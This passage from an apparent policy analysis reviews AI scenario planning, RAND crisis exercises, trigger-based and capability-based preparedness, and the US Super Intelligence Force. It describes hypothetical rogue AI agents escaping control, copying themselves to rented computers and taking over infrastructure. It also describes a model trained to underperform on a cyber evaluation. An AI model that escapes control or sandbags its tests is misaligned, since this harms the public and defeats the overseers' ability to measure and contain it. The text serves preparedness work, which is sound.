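Narrowing the range also matters because some preparations conflict. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to implement, as soon as possible, both measures that help in most scenarios and measures that suit only one. The measures specific to AI Stall include removing regulatory barriers to adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include joint international limits on adoption, if necessary. A government could draft both policies now but could not fully apply both. It would have to decide what evidence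 would make it switch, and workshop participants accordingly called for international monitoring of capabilities with concrete metrics.

### Vivid futures and dull ones

One objection to all these exercises is that dramatic scenarios crowd out dull ones. Superintelligence accounts for only one of CIGI's five rates of progress but appears in three of its five scenarios. A reader could easily conclude that superintelligence by 2030 is more likely than not, although the selection of scenarios provides no evidence for that. Detail can add to the effect, because it makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. If a scenario depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 17 percent.

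The RAND set has a more specific gap, because it includes no future in which researchers find AGI harder to build than they expected. Pavel and colleagues assume from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative. Development halts in two of their eight futures, in one because of a treaty and in the other because of a war.

Pavel and colleagues can defend their choice with a warning they quote from the economist Thomas Schelling, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. These are good reasons to include extreme scenarios, but they do not justify leaving out ordinary ones, which may also need a response.

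In the AI Stall scenario, capabilities barely improve, but criminals and foreign armies keep adopting existing models, and slow defenders suffer. In the Slow Burn scenario, a fall in the AI market leads to cuts in safety research, and governments may later be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. An agency that spent all its planning time on rogue superintelligence might miss either problem.

Evaluations can also test less dramatic scenarios. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning tasks, and a shortage of data limits progress. METR's and AISI's results from that year fit this description poorly. They do not rule out a plateau in 2028, so a planner should keep the scenario but move the slowdown to a later date.

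## Crisis exercises and plans with triggers agreed in advance

Crisis exercises require participants to decide what to do in a scenario, not just read it. RAND has asked officials and analysts to act out crises on the path to AGI as if they were advising the US president. Other researchers have looked for ways to prepare without knowing what AI will do or when. In October 2026 the White House set up a task force to make its own recommendations.

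### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Each exercise simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Ten to 16 people take part for two hours, with no preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, they learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and decide again.

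RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished someone had written. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

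Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. They had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country with AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Testing the company's model could have shown whether it had crossed the threshold, but not how long any advantage would last.

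### The Robot Insurgency

The second report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players were 17 current or former officials, seven of them at the level of principals, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one group came from government, while nine of the 12 in another were junior analysts.

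In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were under way worldwide. They did not learn who was responsible. A week later in the game, they received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

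All four groups struggled with attribution, because the response depended on who the attacker was. Players considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard. Attribution in real incidents has sometimes taken months, rather than the one week in the game.

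Every group wanted to switch off infected machines, but players doubted that the government could do it and did not know which systems were most at risk. Lacking a better guide, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, and suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks it would need to organise a response.

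Players did find some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and make plans to disable dangerous robots.

### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at revealing missing options. A few runs are enough to show that players want to shut down a class of machines but have no plan for doing so. Exercises can also reveal unclear authority, since someone has to give the order and the companies that own or make the machines, some of them foreign, have to carry it out. Two groups also discussed what shutdown switches would mean for security and civil rights.

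The exercises cannot show what would happen in a real crisis. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the players' first decisions could not stop the agents from spreading, and nobody tested whether an electromagnetic pulse would work. The scenario also shaped what players asked for, since a group facing hijacked robots will naturally want a way to turn them off. RAND chose a loss of control because it could cause so much harm, and the demand for shutdown switches is no evidence that such a crisis is likely.

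Agreement among all four groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the groups were a random sample of possible committees, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of committees that would agree would be 40 to 100 percent. The sample was not random, because RAND chose participants for their experience and interest in AI. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

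Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. If groups with this ability agreed sooner, RAND would have some evidence that it helps a committee decide, though not that it would stop the agents. The series has since grown. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. Girven, who co-wrote the report, says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

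### Planning without a date

If an exercise reveals a missing plan, officials still have to decide how much to invest in one and when to use it. AGI forecasts are an unsteady basis for either decision. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

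In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from April, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that planners use forecasts to identify futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. Planners would not need to agree on how likely these futures are, just as they already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. They would write contingency plans for these futures, including ones in which AGI arrives soon, and then choose triggers that would oblige them to reassess their assumptions.

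Sarma and colleagues next match each kind of action to suitable evidence. Security measures should depend on what models can do and whether that changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Retraining programmes can wait for observed effects on jobs. Investment in innovation should continue whatever planners believe about dates. They also want forecasters to estimate how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 20 percent without a new rule on software updates and 12 percent with it. An official deciding on the rule needs to know that it would lower the chance by eight percentage points, which a single forecast of 20 percent does not show.

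Planners watch several indicators because no single one is reliable, and they keep watching them throughout the year because annual reviews may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

Their two example triggers are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both need more detail before anyone could use them. The best models' time horizon has reportedly reached about a working week, so whether they are close to the first trigger depends on how many weeks it requires and at what success rate. For the second, someone would have to define a unit of research and persuade companies to share their records.

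Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND report, while researchers directed them and checked and revised the text. This fits poorly with the report's advice that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but the case for triggers does not depend on who drafted it.

### Capability-based planning

A trigger is of little use if the government cannot carry out the planned action. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with what a government would need to be able to do, an approach military and homeland security planners have long used.

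Two past failures help explain the method. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 scenarios to list the capabilities it needed, but 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues select scenarios by a fixed rule. Their four classes of threat are concentration of power, loss of control, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. Within each class they vary three features, each with two possible values, such as whether the harm is intended. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. If several scenarios fit one combination, they prefer the more severe ones.

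A planner might imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 critical capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".

For each scenario, raters ask whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. The government then chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective without severe side effects. Under a stricter rule, it counts only those in which the capability would decide the outcome.

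The choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Suppose a coordination team would be moderately useful in all four scenarios, while shutting down a data centre would end the crisis in one, with acceptable downsides, and be no use in the other three. Under the no-regret rule, the team scores 100 percent and the shutdown 25 percent. The stricter rule reduces the team's score to zero but leaves the shutdown's unchanged.

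A pilot study produced a similar reversal. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When only decisive measures counted, mobilising institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use rose to 32 percent.

The pilot also suggests why a loss of control would be so hard to manage. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated had no substitute. If each had a 90 percent chance of working and the failures were independent, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28 percent. Improving one would help little if another was missing.

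These results are very preliminary. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and they describe the ranking as tentative. They also avoid assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but counting each scenario once has much the same effect as treating them all as equally likely. A capability that helps in three unlikely scenarios can then outrank one that helps in a single likely scenario. A government with good evidence about the probabilities should use it, at least to check whether the ranking changes.

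### A trigger worked through

Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block a joint response. A government can reduce that risk by settling the details beforehand. The hypothetical trigger below is for when attackers can download a model that breaks into defended networks, which a senior official at Britain's NCSC expects to happen in 2027.

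| Part of the trigger | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Successful runs by an open-weight model on a simulated company network with automatic defences. AISI does 12 runs within ten days of a model's release, with safeguards removed and with fixed tools and computing budget. A run with cheating counts as a failure |
| Value | Three or more successes |
| Second source | The US evaluation centre or another allied tester also gets three or more successes in 12 runs, on a network it designed itself |
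| Who must act | The British technology secretary, with advice from the NCSC |
| Deadline | 14 days for the second test, then 72 hours to issue an order |
| Action | Operators of essential services must disconnect, within a week, any internet-facing equipment that they cannot patch or monitor |
| Standing down | The best open-weight models fail in all of 30 runs against a network with the required repairs and a security team on duty |

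The trigger value is low because attackers can easily try again. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score three or more about 98 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 5 percent about 2 percent of the time. But if AISI tested 20 models this weak in a year, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached the trigger value by luck.

A second, independent test would reduce that chance to less than 1 percent, but it would also miss more of the models in between. A model with a true rate of 20 percent would pass one test 44 percent of the time and both tests 20 percent of the time. The government could therefore warn defenders after the first result and issue the costly order only after the second.

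The action turns advice the NCSC has already given into a duty, so Parliament would have to give the minister the power in advance. To meet the deadline, the second tester would need enough staff and computers to do several runs at once, because twelve runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's typical run would take three weeks if done one after another.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the condition for standing down depends on defences. It also requires more runs than the trigger does, because a few failures are weak evidence of a low success rate. Even if a model fails all 30 runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

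### How the trigger could fail

Suppose that by 2028 every new open-weight model succeeds in all 12 runs. The trigger would have served its purpose once, but the government could not use it to decide when to take a more drastic step, such as moving hospitals to offline systems. That decision would require a harder test, which could take months to build. A government could avoid some of the delay by ordering the next test as soon as a closed model masters the current one, and under that rule AISI would already be building the next test.

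A trigger can also be set beyond what a test can measure, as a month-long time horizon would be on METR's main set of tasks. It might then fire by accident or not at all. The rule should cover what happens when the measure stops working, most simply by requiring the responsible body to meet within a fixed time and choose a replacement measure.

A developer could game the test by training its model to do badly on simulated networks, releasing it after it succeeds in only two of 12 attempts, and leaving users to restore the ability with a little further training. Officials who wanted to avoid an expensive order could also lower the score by cutting the model's computing budget. AISI could make both harder by changing the network regularly, retraining the model before the test, and testing it again a month later with the best agent software then available to the public.

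The simplest failure is that nobody reports the result. Suppose AISI records five successes, but American officials tell their testers to keep their result private. The 14 days pass without a second result, and the minister has no duty to act. This is a realistic worry, since the White House halted the US centre's public assessments in June 2026. The rule could treat silence after 14 days as confirmation and require AISI to inform a parliamentary committee on the same day as the minister. But if the second tester never reported, the chance of a false alarm over 20 weak models would return to one in three. Arranging for a third tester in advance would be better.

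### Assuming the worst

A government that writes such triggers must decide how bad a future to prepare for. In the RAND essay on assuming the worst about AI, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue that events usually determine national security leaders' priorities. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces could take. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones.

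As Britain's influenza plans showed, a plan for one severe crisis can fail in another if it depends on a detail that turns out to be different. Worst-case planning therefore works best when the preparations are general.

Suppose a backup communications network costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in an attack by rogue AI agents. Someone who assumes the attack will happen would buy it, but someone who puts the chance at 1 percent over the network's lifetime would expect a benefit of only $1 billion and would refuse. If the network would also prevent an expected $3 billion of damage from storms and ordinary cyberattacks, both should buy it.

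A harder problem is that people disagree about which outcome is worst, so a president who decides to "assume the worst" must still choose which mistake to risk. In Two Moonshots, players who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who most feared the technology itself were prepared to slow down. In Robot Insurgency, treating an unexplained attack as Chinese could start a war and destroy the cooperation needed against a rogue AI agent.

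The advice therefore works well for deciding which options to prepare but poorly for deciding which to use. A government can prepare both a hotline to Beijing and a plan to deter Chinese aggression, and players in the RAND exercises asked for both. Some preparations are harder to combine, because the other side can see them and may respond. For those, and for anything expensive or hard to reverse, officials need an estimate of likelihood as well as harm.

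### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government now has a body that could make such plans. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. It has 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or around 12 February if it began when the charter was adopted.

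The White House has published little about the task force, so its remit is known mainly from press accounts of the charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water among the task force's subjects. The task force's report is also to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The vice president and the defence secretary are members, and the vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

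The task force will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing legal authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Players in RAND's exercises repeatedly found the government's ability to respond lacking. But if the government needs a new legal power, such as the power to order a company to shut down its robots, a review of existing authorities can at most identify the gap. Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said the task force would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risks.

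Clayton has made incident reporting a priority. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he cites a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The task force is considering whether to make incident reporting compulsory. Compulsory reporting would help with attribution, the problem that most divided RAND's players, because a developer can often recognise its own agents sooner than a victim can. It would not help if someone built an agent on an open-weight model and did not report the incident.

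CISA, the agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, is not on the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. The RAND exercises support that concern, because players did not know which systems to disconnect or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. The task force could consult CISA without making it a member, but a crisis plan would still have to specify who contacts the operators.

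Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Its future is uncertain, because the White House could extend its work after the 120 days or hand its functions to an agency. On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed on deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December the companies are to announce a process to keep their models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls.

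The companies must set up procedures by these dates, but none of the dates is a trigger, because no test result would require the government to act. The task force could change that in its February report by naming one measure, the official who must respond to it, and the power that official would use.
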